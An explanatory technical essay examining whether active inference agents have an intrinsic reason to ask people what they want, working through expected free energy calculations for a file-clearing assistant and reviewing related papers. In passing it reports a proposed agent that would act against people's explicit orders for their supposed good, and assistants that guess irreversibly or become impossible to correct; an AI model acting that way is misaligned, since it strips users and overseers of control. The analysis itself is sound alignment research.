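# Information gain about human preferences as a reason for active inference agents to ask people

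## The claim and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, and some researchers now use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings, updates its beliefs from observations, and chooses actions using a single score that counts both getting preferred results and learning. Some proponents think the learning part is useful for AI safety because an agent that is unsure what a person wants would tend to find out, and an obvious way to do that is to ask.

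The claim is that active inference gives an agent a built-in reason to ask people what they want. Suppose a user tells an assistant to clear the old files out of a project folder. The user could want them archived or deleted. Deletion frees the space but is hard to undo, while archiving keeps files the user may have wanted gone. The assistant can guess, look at what the user did with other folders, or ask. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts and whose guidance it should follow. The question is a query, an action meant to obtain an answer or an appraisal from a principal. Theta stands for the principal's preferences, which the agent does not know.

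### What the proponents say

The fullest statement comes from Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, a roadmap for building agents that learn the structure of their world, including the people in it. In active inference, an agent's model of the world also contains its preferences, so an assistant that could infer a person's model would learn what the person wants. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent "empathetic" if it forms beliefs about the mental states of others, and write that such an agent is "naturally curious about other agents". Their example, which is close to the case of the files, is an assistant that "might initially ask clarifying questions about a user's request" to avoid misreading the task.

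In one sentence, the agent's actions "must resolve ambiguity about other agents", but in the next, the agent only "might" prefer to communicate with them. The weaker wording is safer because the score has no term specifically for asking questions. Da Costa and colleagues also warn that an agent could use a good model of a person to deceive that person.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes a related claim based on surprise, which is a different quantity from information gain. Wen proposes a multi-agent system in which large language models hold beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences, so that people can read and amend them. Wen asserts, without deriving it, that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback", where corrigibility means roughly a willingness to let people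 correct or stop the system. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to an observation. An agent can keep it low by arranging for fewer unexpected things to happen, so minimising it is not obviously a reason to invite criticism.

Both papers are conceptual, and neither reports an experiment in which an agent unsure of a person's preferences asked about them. Da Costa and colleagues describe their whole discussion of alignment as conceptual and add that agents able to represent other agents with different models do not exist yet. Wen also describes the language-based framework as conceptual and leaves the tests for later, including a measure of how agents respond to human feedback during a task.

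Two papers from 2026 come somewhat closer. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) consider almost the same situation as the file assistant's. A user leaves out a constraint, a preference or a file, and the agent scores asking a clarifying question against looking something up, calling a tool or going ahead. Most of their experiments, though, are a form of Twenty Questions in which language models had to identify a hidden item among 25 to 300 candidates by asking about its attributes, with answers supplied from a table. These experiments measure how well the models choose questions when asking is already the task.

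Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. In one version, an agent treated its partner's concern for others as a hidden variable and scored actions higher if it expected to learn about that variable from them. Learning about the partner did little by itself. The agents sustained cooperation only when the designers also gave the partner's payoff enough weight in the agent's own score. In this game at least, an agent can seek to learn about someone without giving weight to their interests, and the claim about asking covers only the learning.

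### Beliefs and preferences

An active inference agent infers the hidden states of the world, s, from the observations they produce, o. To do this, it needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution P(o, s). This distribution is the product of a prior P(s), the probability of each state before the observation, and a likelihood P(o | s), the probability of each observation given each state. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual form of the model, which also includes how the agent's actions change the state of the world.

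The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Suppose the assistant initially considers "archive" and "delete" equally likely. It then notices that the user's disk is nearly full. Its model gives this observation probability 0.8 if the user wants deletion and 0.4 if the user wants an archive. Multiplying each by one half gives 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing 0.4 by their sum, 0.6, gives a belief of two thirds in deletion. In problems of realistic size, that sum runs over too many states to compute, so the agent uses an approximate belief, Q(s), and fits it by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Expected free energy is the counterpart for observations the agent has not made yet.

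The agent's prior preferences are also a probability distribution, P(o | C), which gives high probability to the observations the agent should bring about and low probability to those it should avoid. C stands for the settings that determine the preferences. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) explains this as labelling every outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". The file assistant might have a high prior preference for a message of thanks and a very low one for a complaint about a lost file. Readers who know reinforcement learning can think of the logarithm of P(o | C) as a reward.

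A prior preference is written as a probability, but it describes what the agent wants to observe, not what it expects to observe. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use terms from philosophy to make this distinction. They call an agent's probabilities for hidden states and model parameters its beliefs, and its prior preferences over observations its desires. So P(o | C) belongs to the agent and theta belongs to the principal, and the definitions don't connect the two.

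### Expected free energy

A plan, or "policy" in the literature, is a sequence of actions, written π. Its expected free energy is

G(π) = − E[ ln P(o | C) ] − E[ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

E is an average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. Q(s | π) is its belief about the hidden states under the plan before the new observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. Both terms are in nats when the logarithm is natural (ln). A bit, the corresponding unit for base 2, is about 0.69 nats.

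The first average is the pragmatic value, which is high when the plan is likely to bring observations the agent prefers. The second is the epistemic value, or expected information gain, which is how much the observation will change the agent's beliefs on average. Expected free energy is minus the pragmatic value minus the epistemic value, so lower scores are better. The agent converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each plan, and the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to be chosen. There is no separate parameter for curiosity, although a designer can shift the balance between the two values by making the prior preferences sharper or flatter.

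If the agent is uncertain about theta, learning theta counts towards the epistemic value, which is what would make a query attractive. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a 2020 synthesis of the theory, distinguishes information gain about hidden states ("salience") from information gain about the model's parameters ("novelty"). Theta could be either a state or a parameter. A passing wish about one folder looks like a state, while a lasting dislike of clutter looks more like a parameter.

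The standard demonstration uses a T-shaped maze. In Wilson and colleagues' version, one arm contains cheese and the other a shock, and the agent can go left, go right, or first consult a cue. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of scoring plans in such a maze. Agents that maximised pragmatic value alone went after the reward and neglected the cue. Agents that maximised information gain alone explored for the sake of exploring. Only agents that used the full expected free energy sought information and then used it.

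The claim about people replaces the cue with a person. The analogy is limited because a person can misunderstand the question or get tired of answering it. The cue example also slightly overstates the advantage of expected free energy, since an agent that maximises expected utility over the whole plan, and accounts for how the cue will change its next move, would visit the cue too.

### Risk and ambiguity

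The same score has a second form:

G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ) + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The first term, the risk, is the gap between the observations the plan will probably bring and those the agent prefers. The second, the ambiguity, is the entropy H averaged over hidden states. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the observation would be to someone who already knew the hidden state. A vague reply has higher ambiguity than a plain "delete them".

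One substitution turns one form into the other. Expected information gain equals the mutual information between states and observations, which is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. If this difference replaces the epistemic value, the entropy combines with the pragmatic term to make the risk. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

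Da Costa and colleagues argue from risk and ambiguity. The ambiguity term measures only the noise in the observations, so their phrase "resolving ambiguity about" a person can mislead, because it sounds like learning what the person wants. A question that the user will answer clearly has zero ambiguity, and so does saying nothing and predictably hearing nothing back. The two options differ in the spread of answers that the assistant considers possible, and the formula above includes that spread in the risk.

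The formula in Da Costa and colleagues' paper measures risk over hidden states, whereas this one measures it over observations. Champion and colleagues show that the state version is only an upper bound on the observation version. The state version also leaves out the spread of possible answers. If the agent has flat preferences over hidden states, asking and staying silent score the same. Da Costa and colleagues note that their score bounds expected utility plus expected information gain, and the curiosity they describe is much easier to see in those two quantities. But minimising a bound does not guarantee that the agent picks the more informative plan.

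The state version also restricts which preferences a designer can specify. Champion and colleagues give an example that amounts to a sensor that is right 60 percent of the time, where no preferences over states correspond to preferring one reading with probability 0.8.

### Where the epistemic term comes from

The division into epistemic and pragmatic (or "extrinsic") value goes back to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. Wen cites this paper for the idea that expected information gain should direct exploration. The division offered an answer to the problem of when to explore and when to exploit. The agent gathers information until there is no more to gain, after which only pragmatic value distinguishes its options.

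The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this quantity in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He used Claude Shannon's measure of information and a prior probability distribution over the unknown parameter to rate an experiment by how much the experimenter should learn from it on average. The quantity is still called Lindley's measure, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) mention in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. If an active inference agent has no prior preferences, its score reduces to Lindley's measure.

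Lindley applied the measure to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The file assistant, however, has to decide what to do with the files. A reply could tell it a good deal about the user without changing that decision, and the epistemic term would still assign value to the reply.

The agents' curiosity follows from the score, which is to some extent a choice. Sajid, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proposed an alternative without the ambiguity term, whose agents do not seek information. They keep the usual definition because they want to model agents that do. In 2024, Champion and colleagues found the foundations unsettled. They could derive the information-gain form from risk over observations, but nobody had proposed a justification for starting there. A different starting point did have a justification,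 but the information-gain form does not follow from it. So "naturally curious" is a fair description of agents that use this score, but their curiosity is weak evidence that capable agents in general will take an interest in what people want.

### Four steps from uncertainty to a useful answer

For the assistant to end up asking, and for the asking to do any good, four things have to hold.

1. The agent represents the person's preferences as unknown. The assistant's model needs a variable for theta, with probability on both "archive" and "delete". If its designers simply wrote a preference for empty folders into P(o | C), the assistant has nothing to find out about the user.

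2. The agent expects a question to be informative about those preferences. In its model, the user's answer has to depend on what the user wants. An assistant whose model predicts that users click "yes" on every dialogue box expects to learn nothing from one more.

3. The question beats the other available actions. It competes with guessing, with reading through the user's past behaviour and with asking someone else, and it takes up the user's time. Dutta and colleagues state the rule for their own system: the agent should acquire more context only when the expected reduction in relevant uncertainty justifies the cost.

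4. The answer still reflects what the person wants. The wording of the question, or something the assistant did earlier, may have pushed the user towards one reply. This failure is harder to spot than silence, because the assistant has asked, has received an answer, and is now more confident than before.

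## Where a person's preferences sit in the agent's model

The claim that active inference agents have a reason to ask people about their preferences assumes that the agent is uncertain about those preferences. A standard active inference agent is not uncertain in this way, because its model has no variable for the person's preferences. It has its own prior preferences, P(o | C), which a designer specifies in advance and the agent treats as fixed while it learns about the rest of the world.

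In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write the score with terms for risk, ambiguity and information gain about the model's parameters. Two terms cover information gain, one for how hidden states produce observations and one for how actions change hidden states. Neither covers information about the preferences. Torresan and colleagues say that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so somebody has to specify it in advance. They cite two exceptions, both discussed below.

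The designer's choice of preferences can affect how far ahead an agent must plan, even in toy problems. In *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023), an agent had to cross a small grid. It needed to plan the whole eight-step route when only the goal square was marked as preferred, but could find the way by planning four steps ahead when preferences rose gradually towards the goal.

An agent can have a vague preference without any doubt about what to aim for. Torresan and colleagues compared "hard" goals, which put nearly all the probability on one square of a grid, with "soft" goals, which spread it over the squares according to their distance from the target. A soft goal still gives the squares a definite ranking. Similarly, an assistant whose P(o | C) gives 0.5 to archived files and 0.5 to deleted files likes both results equally, so it has no doubt for a question to settle.

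### When a question carries information

So a designer who wants the agent to ask has to put theta (θ in the formulas) into the model. For a query q and an answer a, the epistemic value of asking is the mutual information

I(θ; a | q) = E[ KL( Q(θ | a, q) ‖ Q(θ) ) ]

The expected information gain from asking q is zero if P(a | θ, q) is the same for every value of θ that the agent considers possible. Every design must therefore make the answer depend on θ in the agent's model.

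An active inference system can interact with people without explicitly modelling their preferences. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, describe several ways to build an interactive system on active inference. In one, the user is simply part of the environment, and the system has no explicit model of the user. In another, the system models the user as a second active inference agent with its own preferences. Murray-Smith and colleagues list how best to represent human preferences as an open challenge.

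The condition also depends on which values the agent considers possible. Suppose the assistant expects the user to give the answer matching theta nine times in ten. With even odds on "archive" and "delete", the expected information gain from asking is 0.37 nats. With 99 percent on "delete", it is about 0.02 nats, and with 100 percent it is zero. The formula uses the agent's belief about theta, not theta's true value, so an agent that is certain has no epistemic reason to ask even if it is wrong.

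Such an agent is also hard to correct. If the user says "archive them" without being asked, an assistant that was 99 percent sure the user wanted deletion still gives deletion a probability of 92 percent, and one that was 100 percent sure stays at 100 percent. A designer could cause this by accident, for example by estimating theta from earlier users who all wanted deletion and then fixing it at that value.

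### Theta as the cause of appraisals

There are at least four ways to bring preferences that the designer has not simply fixed into the model, and they give quite different reasons to ask. The most direct makes theta a hidden state that generates the person's appraisals. The model contains P(a | x, θ), the probability of appraisal a when the agent does x and the person's preferences are theta. The agent's own preference is fixed and simple, say P(good | C) = 0.95 and P(bad | C) = 0.05. Its score for doing x is

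G(x) = − E[ ln P(a | C) ] − I(θ; a | x)

We assume that the user is pleased exactly when x matches theta. A good appraisal then adds 0.05 nats to the score and a bad one adds 3.0, where lower is better. The expected value of the first term is 1.5 nats if the assistant guesses at even odds, and 0.05 if it asks, gets a truthful answer and acts on it.

In this example, the agent's reason to ask comes from the pragmatic term. If the assistant deletes the files and waits for the reaction, the reaction reveals theta as fully as an answer would. Asking and deleting each yield 0.69 nats of information, so the epistemic term is the same for both.

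Sajid, Ball and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated frozen lake, where one square held a goal and another a hole, and the agent did not know at first which was which. Agents without prior preferences reached the goal in only about half the episodes, because they learned just as much by falling into the hole. Agents that preferred the goal reached it almost every time. Similarly, a person would presumably care whether an agent deleted their files, even if the agent learned just as much either way.

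The hearing-aid agent described in a later section has this design. It learns its wearer's taste from appraisals, but its fixed preference is for good appraisals, which are only a sign that the wearer got what they wanted.

Da Costa and colleagues sketch a variant in which the agent has a fixed preference for low harm to a person, where harm means how improbable the person's experience is under that person's own model of the world. The agent cannot observe harm directly, so it has to infer it. It therefore treats a reply such as "delete them" as evidence about the person's well-being rather than as a binding instruction. They accept that such an agent would do what makes people better off even against their explicit orders, and suggest that designers may need to limit what it can do until it understands people well enough.

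### Preferences that depend on theta

A designer can also leave appraisals out of the preferences and have the agent prefer whatever the person prefers. This replaces P(o | C) with P(o | θ):

G(π) = − E[ ln P(o | θ) ] − I(θ; o | π)

E now averages over the agent's belief about theta as well as its predicted observations. The agent prefers to see the files archived if theta is "archive" and gone if theta is "delete".

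The order of averaging affects how much the agent can gain from asking a question. Suppose P(o | θ) gives 0.99 to the result the user wants and 0.01 to the other one. If an assistant with even odds on θ takes the logarithms first and then averages them, as in the formula, it gets −2.31 for either action. If the designer averages the two distributions first, each result has probability 0.5, and the logarithm is −0.69. An assistant that knows θ and acts on it gets −0.01 under either method. Learning what the user wants therefore gains the agent 2.3 nats under the formula but only 0.7 under the shortcut, because the shortcut replaces uncertainty about the user's preference with a mild preference of the agent's own.

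A bigger problem is that P(o | θ) specifies only which results the agent should prefer, not what the person will say. Unless the designer adds a model of the person's answers, P(a | θ, q), or of their reactions to what the agent does, no observation depends on θ, and the agent stays uncertain about it. Seeing the results of its own actions doesn't help. If the agent deletes some files, for example, it will see that they are gone whether or not the person wanted them deleted. If the model includes answers but not reactions, the agent can learn about θ only by asking.

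Da Costa and colleagues come closest to this with a preference distribution that depends on the history of the agent's data, which can be anything the agent has recorded. The preferences can therefore change as the agent learns, but this gives it a reason to ask people questions only if its model connects their future answers to the preferences it will end up with.

### Preferences learned from the agent's own experience

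The exceptions that Torresan and colleagues cite are both methods by which an agent learns its prior preferences. One comes from Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They gave the agent a hyperprior, which is a prior distribution over the preference distribution itself. In practice the agent keeps a count c for each kind of outcome, and every count starts at 1. After each episode it updates the counts and reads its expected preferences off them:

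c_i ← c_i + η r_i

P(outcome i | C) = c_i / Σ c_k

Here r_i is how often outcome i occurred, η is a learning rate, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent comes to prefer the outcomes it encounters most often.

In a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there. Sajid, Ball and colleagues had seen something similar on the frozen lake. In one set of runs, the agents were uncertain about both the environment and their own preferences, so at first they had reason to visit every square. After five trials, they had learned to prefer the hole and went straight to it.

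These agents explore because they are uncertain about their own preferences. The claim about asking is similar, but it concerns a person's preferences, and there is no person in these agents' model. If the file assistant learned this way and archived the first five folders, its counts would go from 1 and 1 to 6 and 1 (with η at 1), and its preference for archiving would rise from 0.5 to 0.86, whatever the user wanted. If it counted the user's messages as outcomes, a run of bad guesses that drew complaints would teach it to prefer complaints.

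Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that removing the reward removes the only clear channel through which a designer can control the agent, and they advise against the method for applications such as autonomous vehicles.

The other exception, *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), has the agent learn its prior preferences from expert demonstrations, because it is unclear how anyone should set them. It reports results comparable to those of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. The preferences now come from other people, but nothing in the method makes the agent ask them questions.

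### Giving weight to someone else's score

In the fourth design, the agent adds another agent's expected free energy to its own. Albarracin and colleagues used this in their Prisoner's Dilemma simulations. For a move x, the score is

G(x) = (1 − λ) G_self(x) + λ G_other(x) − I(λ′; a | x)

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the agent's own result counts, to 1, where only the partner's does. The last term is the expected information gain about the partner's own weight, λ′, from the partner's next move, a. In these simulations, G_self and G_other are just expected payoffs with the sign reversed.

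Theta does not appear. The agent knows the partner's payoffs from the start and is uncertain only about how the partner behaves, including how much the partner cares about the agent. For the agent to ask what the partner wants, a designer would have to make G_other depend on an unknown theta, give the agent a model of the partner's answers, and add information gain about theta to the last term.

The weight λ also does not multiply the information term, so an agent with λ = 0 gets as much credit for learning about its partner as one with λ = 0.6. Two agents with λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 percent of rounds, while two with λ = 0 essentially never did, although the agents in both pairs were equally able to learn about their partners.

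What the agent learns does not change the weight either, because the designer fixes it. In another test, an agent with λ = 0.6 played with a partner that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so it earned nothing while the partner earned the maximum payoff.

Albarracin and colleagues argue that active inference puts the partner's welfare, the agent's own preferences and the value of information on one scale, whereas a reinforcement learning agent would need concern for others and an exploration bonus as separate additions. The argument has some merit for information, but concern for the partner is an addition in their model too. They themselves say that any architecture that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's results should behave the same way.

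### Telling what people want from what they get wrong

Even if the designer has done all of this properly, and the agent is unsure about θ and expects answers to depend on it, those answers also depend on the person's mistakes, beliefs and mood at the time. A fuller model of answers is P(a | θ, e, q), where e stands for these other influences. The agent sees only the answer a, so it faces the identification problem of working out how much of a comes from θ and how much from e.

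Suppose the user wants to keep a copy of every file but wrongly believes that the company server already has one. When the assistant asks about the folder, the user says "delete". The assistant's model doesn't represent mistaken beliefs about servers. It still assumes that answers match theta nine times in ten and that each one is independent evidence. After three replies of "delete", its odds that the user wants the folder deleted have risen from even to 729 to 1. A fourth question has an expected information gain of about 0.002 nats, compared with 0.37 for the first. The assistant now has practically no epistemic reason to keep asking, even though it is wrong about what the user wants.

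Now suppose the model gives an even chance that the user holds such a belief, in which case the user says "delete" nine times in ten whatever theta is. After three replies of "delete", the assistant gives deletion a probability of 67 percent. Further "delete" replies never raise it above two thirds, because the belief and a real preference for deletion predict them equally well. A different question, such as whether there is another copy of the folder, could distinguish the two.

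A person can also be wrong about the assistant, not just the files. Murray-Smith and colleagues point out that when a person and a computer each have a model of the other, the person's actions depend on how they expect the computer to respond. A user who expects the assistant to make a mess of archiving might say "just leave them". Any record of answers can also be explained equally well by supposing that the person wants the opposite and reliably says the wrong thing. Only assumptions about people rule this out.

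The natural reply is that the agent can also learn the error model. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate of someone's well-being is only as good as the agent's model of that person, but they say the agent can improve the model in the usual Bayesian way, by looking for the one that fits the data best with the least complexity. They note that researchers in computational psychiatry already do this when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. In the file example, the agent would treat the mistaken belief as another unknown and assign epistemic value to questions about it.

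This seems right but incomplete, because data can only distinguish between explanations that predict different data. When two explanations make the same predictions, a penalty on complexity favors the simpler one, which may be wrong because people's reasons for what they say are not always simple.

The simulations by Albarracin and colleagues contain an example of an agent confusing a partner's preferences with another trait, although they do not present it as one. Their agent estimates several things about its partner at once, including the partner's concern for others, λ′, and a general bias towards cooperating, b. These two appear in the formula for the partner's behaviour only as the sum b + 5λ′. A partner with λ′ = 0.4 and no bias therefore behaves exactly like one with λ′ = 0.2 and a bias of 1, and the agent cannot tell them apart however many rounds it plays. When the agent played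 a partner whose λ′ was 0.7, its estimate of the bias became strongly positive, even though the partner's decision rule contained no such bias.

The agent has a safeguard against trusting a bad model of its partner. It relies on what it has learned only to the extent that its candidate explanations agree about the partner's next move. Explanations that differ only in how they split the same sum between bias and concern always predict the same move, so the safeguard does not detect the difference. To separate them, the agent would need evidence from outside the game, such as a partner whose concern for others is already known from another source.

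## How expected information gain leads to a question

Once theta is in the model and the answers depend on it, an agent can learn about theta by asking. It will ask only if the question scores better than every other action it could take. In the simplest version of the file assistant example, expected information gain favors other actions over asking.

### Working out the scores

The assistant first lists its possible actions, which are to archive the folder, delete it, ask the user which they want, or wait. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the folder archived and 0.3 to the user wanting it deleted. It expects the user's answer to match their actual preference, theta, 90 percent of the time.

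Next, the agent predicts that the user will say "archive" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "delete" with probability 0.34. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants an archive would rise from 0.7 to 0.63 / 0.66 = 0.955 after "archive" and fall to 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.206 after "delete".

The assistant then measures how far each answer would move its belief, using the KL divergence. The answer "archive" moves it by 0.210 nats, and "delete", which is the less expected answer, by 0.521. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the epistemic value of asking:

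0.66 × 0.210 + 0.34 × 0.521 = 0.316 nats

We can calculate the expected information gain of the other actions in the same way. The assistant learns nothing by waiting. If it archives the folder, it will see how the user reacts. We assume for now that the user is clearly pleased if they wanted an archive and clearly displeased if they didn't. The reaction then removes all the assistant's uncertainty, so the expected information gain is the whole entropy of its current belief, 0.611 nats. Deleting the folder would be just as informative. The assistant therefore learns nearly twice as much by archiving or deleting as by asking, because one in ten of the user's answers is wrong, whereas we have assumed that reactions are always reliable.

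These steps also apply to actions other than questions. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) applies them to everything a chatbot might say next, so a recommendation can have as much epistemic value as a question. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses the same two-part score to choose the next design in experiments on human participants.

### What makes the assistant ask

The last step is to add the pragmatic value and compare the options. The assistant's prior preferences are about the user's reaction, which can be pleased, neutral or displeased. Asking and waiting both get a neutral reaction. The assistant has no preference between the possible answers, so the answer doesn't affect the pragmatic value.

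Suppose the preferred probabilities are 0.60 for pleased, 0.35 for neutral and 0.05 for displeased. The negated pragmatic value of archiving at once is then 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 2.996 = 1.256. Subtracting the information gain leaves a score of 0.645. For asking, the negated pragmatic value is 1.050 and the score is 0.734. The assistant chooses the action with the lower score, so it archives the folder without asking.

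If the designer lowers the preferred probability of "displeased" to 0.01 and raises "neutral" to 0.39, archiving at once scores 1.128 and asking scores 0.626, so the assistant asks.

| Action | Information gain | Cost, displeased at 0.05 | Score | Cost, displeased at 0.01 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.611 | 1.256 | 0.645 | 1.739 | 1.128 |
| Delete | 0.611 | 2.250 | 1.639 | 3.377 | 2.766 |
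| Ask | 0.316 | 1.050 | 0.734 | 0.942 | 0.626 |
| Wait | 0 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 0.942 | 0.942 |

The information gain is the same in both cases. What changed the decision was how much the assistant dislikes displeasing the user.

The cost columns show what the assistant would do without an epistemic term. Even with the milder preferences, asking and waiting (1.050 each) score better than archiving (1.256), so the assistant would leave the folder alone. The epistemic term breaks the tie between asking and waiting in favour of asking, but it also favours archiving over asking by 0.295 nats. With the milder preferences, that advantage is large enough to make the assistant archive the folder on a guess.

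So curiosity gives the assistant a reason to ask rather than do nothing, but the assistant will ask rather than guess only if it also dislikes displeasing the user.

This assumes that the user's reaction is easy to see, but a user might not open the folder for months. If the assistant expects to see a reaction only half the time, and a neutral face otherwise, archiving yields 0.305 nats, slightly less than asking. With the milder preferences, the score for archiving becomes 0.848, and the assistant asks. Curiosity therefore gives the agent the most reason to ask when it would not otherwise find out whether it had done the right thing.

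Preferences also discourage guessing in published simulations. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, describe an agent that must name the right colour after looking at three coloured balls one at a time. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball matters. They set the log preferences at 2 nats for "correct", 0 for no feedback and −6 for "incorrect". An agent that knows the rule looks at the centre ball, then at the ball that matters, and then chooses. With these preferences the file assistant would also ask, though by a margin of only 0.1 nats. Without the epistemic term it would still prefer asking to guessing, by 0.4 nats.

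The agent's behavior also depends on how it turns scores into a choice. In the standard scheme, the probability of an action is proportional to e to the power of minus its score, and many simulations then take the most probable action. With the milder preferences, an assistant that instead picked at random with these probabilities would archive 34 percent of the time, ask 31 percent, wait 23 percent and delete 13 percent. That deletion rate is too high for a file assistant that thinks the user probably wants to keep the folder.

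### Planning past the question

The scores so far cover one step, so they include the user's neutral reaction to the question but not what the assistant could do with the answer, which is the main reason a person would ask.

Friston, with a partly different group of co-authors, had proposed a way to include it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, have the agent work out what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would then do. The expected free energy of an action x becomes

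G(x) = G₁(x) + E[ G(x′) ]

where G₁ is the one-step score and x′ is the next action, scored with the belief the agent would hold by then. The average is over the observations that x might bring and the actions the agent would be likely to take after each. "Sophisticated" is a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs, in this case the agent's own future ones.

Suppose the file assistant has two moves, can deal with the folder only once, and takes the best action after each answer. It has the milder preferences, under which it earlier archived without asking. If it asks, archiving scores 0.439 after the answer "archive", and deleting scores 0.514 after the answer "delete". The average is 0.464, so asking first has a total score of 0.734 + 0.464 = 1.198. Archiving first and then waiting scores 0.645 + 1.050 = 1.695. The assistant now asks because asking first has the lower score,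 although its beliefs and preferences are the same as before.

Curiosity is not responsible for the change. Both plans end with the user reacting to what the assistant did, and that reaction reveals theta, so both yield 0.611 nats in total. The epistemic terms cancel, and the whole difference of 0.497 nats comes from the pragmatic term. An assistant with no epistemic term that planned two moves ahead would also ask. For that assistant the next-best plan is to leave the folder alone, and asking beats it by 0.29 nats. (This margin is the decision value of information, which the section on active preference elicitation takes up.)

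The simpler way to plan several steps is to add up the one-step scores. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that this amounts to planning as if the agent's beliefs would not change along the way, even though the agent does update them when an observation arrives. For the file assistant, "ask, then archive" and "archive, then ask" would both score 0.645 + 0.734 = 1.379, even though the answer can inform the decision to archive only if the assistant asks first.

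*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) formalises this weakness for problems in which the agent can see the state of the world and knows how its actions change that state. In the limit where preferences become infinitely sharp, the standard scheme maximises reward one step ahead but not over longer horizons, while the recursive scheme does so over any finite horizon.

Friston and colleagues show the difference by simulating a rat in the T-maze. The rat had two moves in each of 32 trials and could consult a cue that was right 95 percent of the time. At first, rats that planned one move ahead and rats that planned two both went to the cue. Friston and colleagues then made the cue slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1 nat. The rat that planned one move ahead stayed where it was and learned nothing, while the rat that planned two still consulted the cue.

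A question that mildly irritates the user is like the unpleasant cue. With two moves and the milder preferences, the file assistant would ask if the irritation were no more than 0.497 nats. With one move, it doesn't ask even when the question causes no irritation.

Planning further ahead soon takes much more computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows combinatorially with the planning horizon (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*). Friston and colleagues kept their search manageable by dropping any branch with a probability below 1/16. This threshold is reasonable in a maze, but an assistant that used it would ignore a one-in-twenty chance that the user wanted to keep the files, however bad it would be to delete them.

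Planning ahead also helps an agent choose which question to ask. Dutta and colleagues compared language models playing Twenty Questions with an optimal strategy, which they computed by working backwards from the end of the game. They point out that always picking the most informative next question is not optimal over a whole game, because a question can be valuable for the questions it makes possible. (The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used more questions than the optimal strategy needed.)

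For example, the user from the previous section wrongly believes that the server has a copy of every file. Knowing whether the user believes this gives the assistant no information about theta by itself, so an assistant that looks one step ahead and counts only information about theta assigns no epistemic value to a question about backups. But an assistant planning two questions ahead could see that the reply would help it interpret the next answer.

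### When to stop asking

A question takes up the user's time, and the agent needs some way to decide when another one isn't worth it. Dutta and colleagues derive a simple rule. The agent should ask when

I(θ; a | q) > λ c(q)

Here c(q) is the amount of a resource the question uses, such as seconds or tokens, and λ converts that amount into nats. If several questions pass the test, the agent picks the one with the largest surplus. The derivation assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly, that it has no preference between the possible answers, and that not asking scores zero. The last assumption makes the rule favour questions more than the scores above do, because it ignores what the agent would learn by acting.

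Suppose a question takes five seconds and λ is 0.02 nats per second, so the time penalty is 0.1 nats. The first question has an expected information gain of 0.316 nats, so the assistant asks it. If the user says "archive", the expected gain from a second, independent answer is only 0.073 nats, and the assistant stops. If the user says "delete", which contradicts what the assistant believed, the expected gain from a second question is 0.253 nats, and the assistant asks again.

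The agent asks fewer questions as it becomes more certain, because it can usually predict the answer. After two replies of "archive", the expected information gain from a third question would be 0.009 nats. In the T-maze, once the reward had been on the left for long enough, the two-move rat stopped consulting the cue and went straight to the left arm. It did this from trial 16, or from trial 12 when the cue was unpleasant. An assistant that stopped asking in this way would not find out that the user had changed their mind until the user complained.

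Noisy answers are worth less. The table gives the value of one question when the assistant believes "archive" with probability 0.7.

| How often answers match theta | Value of asking (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.316 |
| 80% | 0.164 |
| 70% | 0.069 |
| 50% | 0 |

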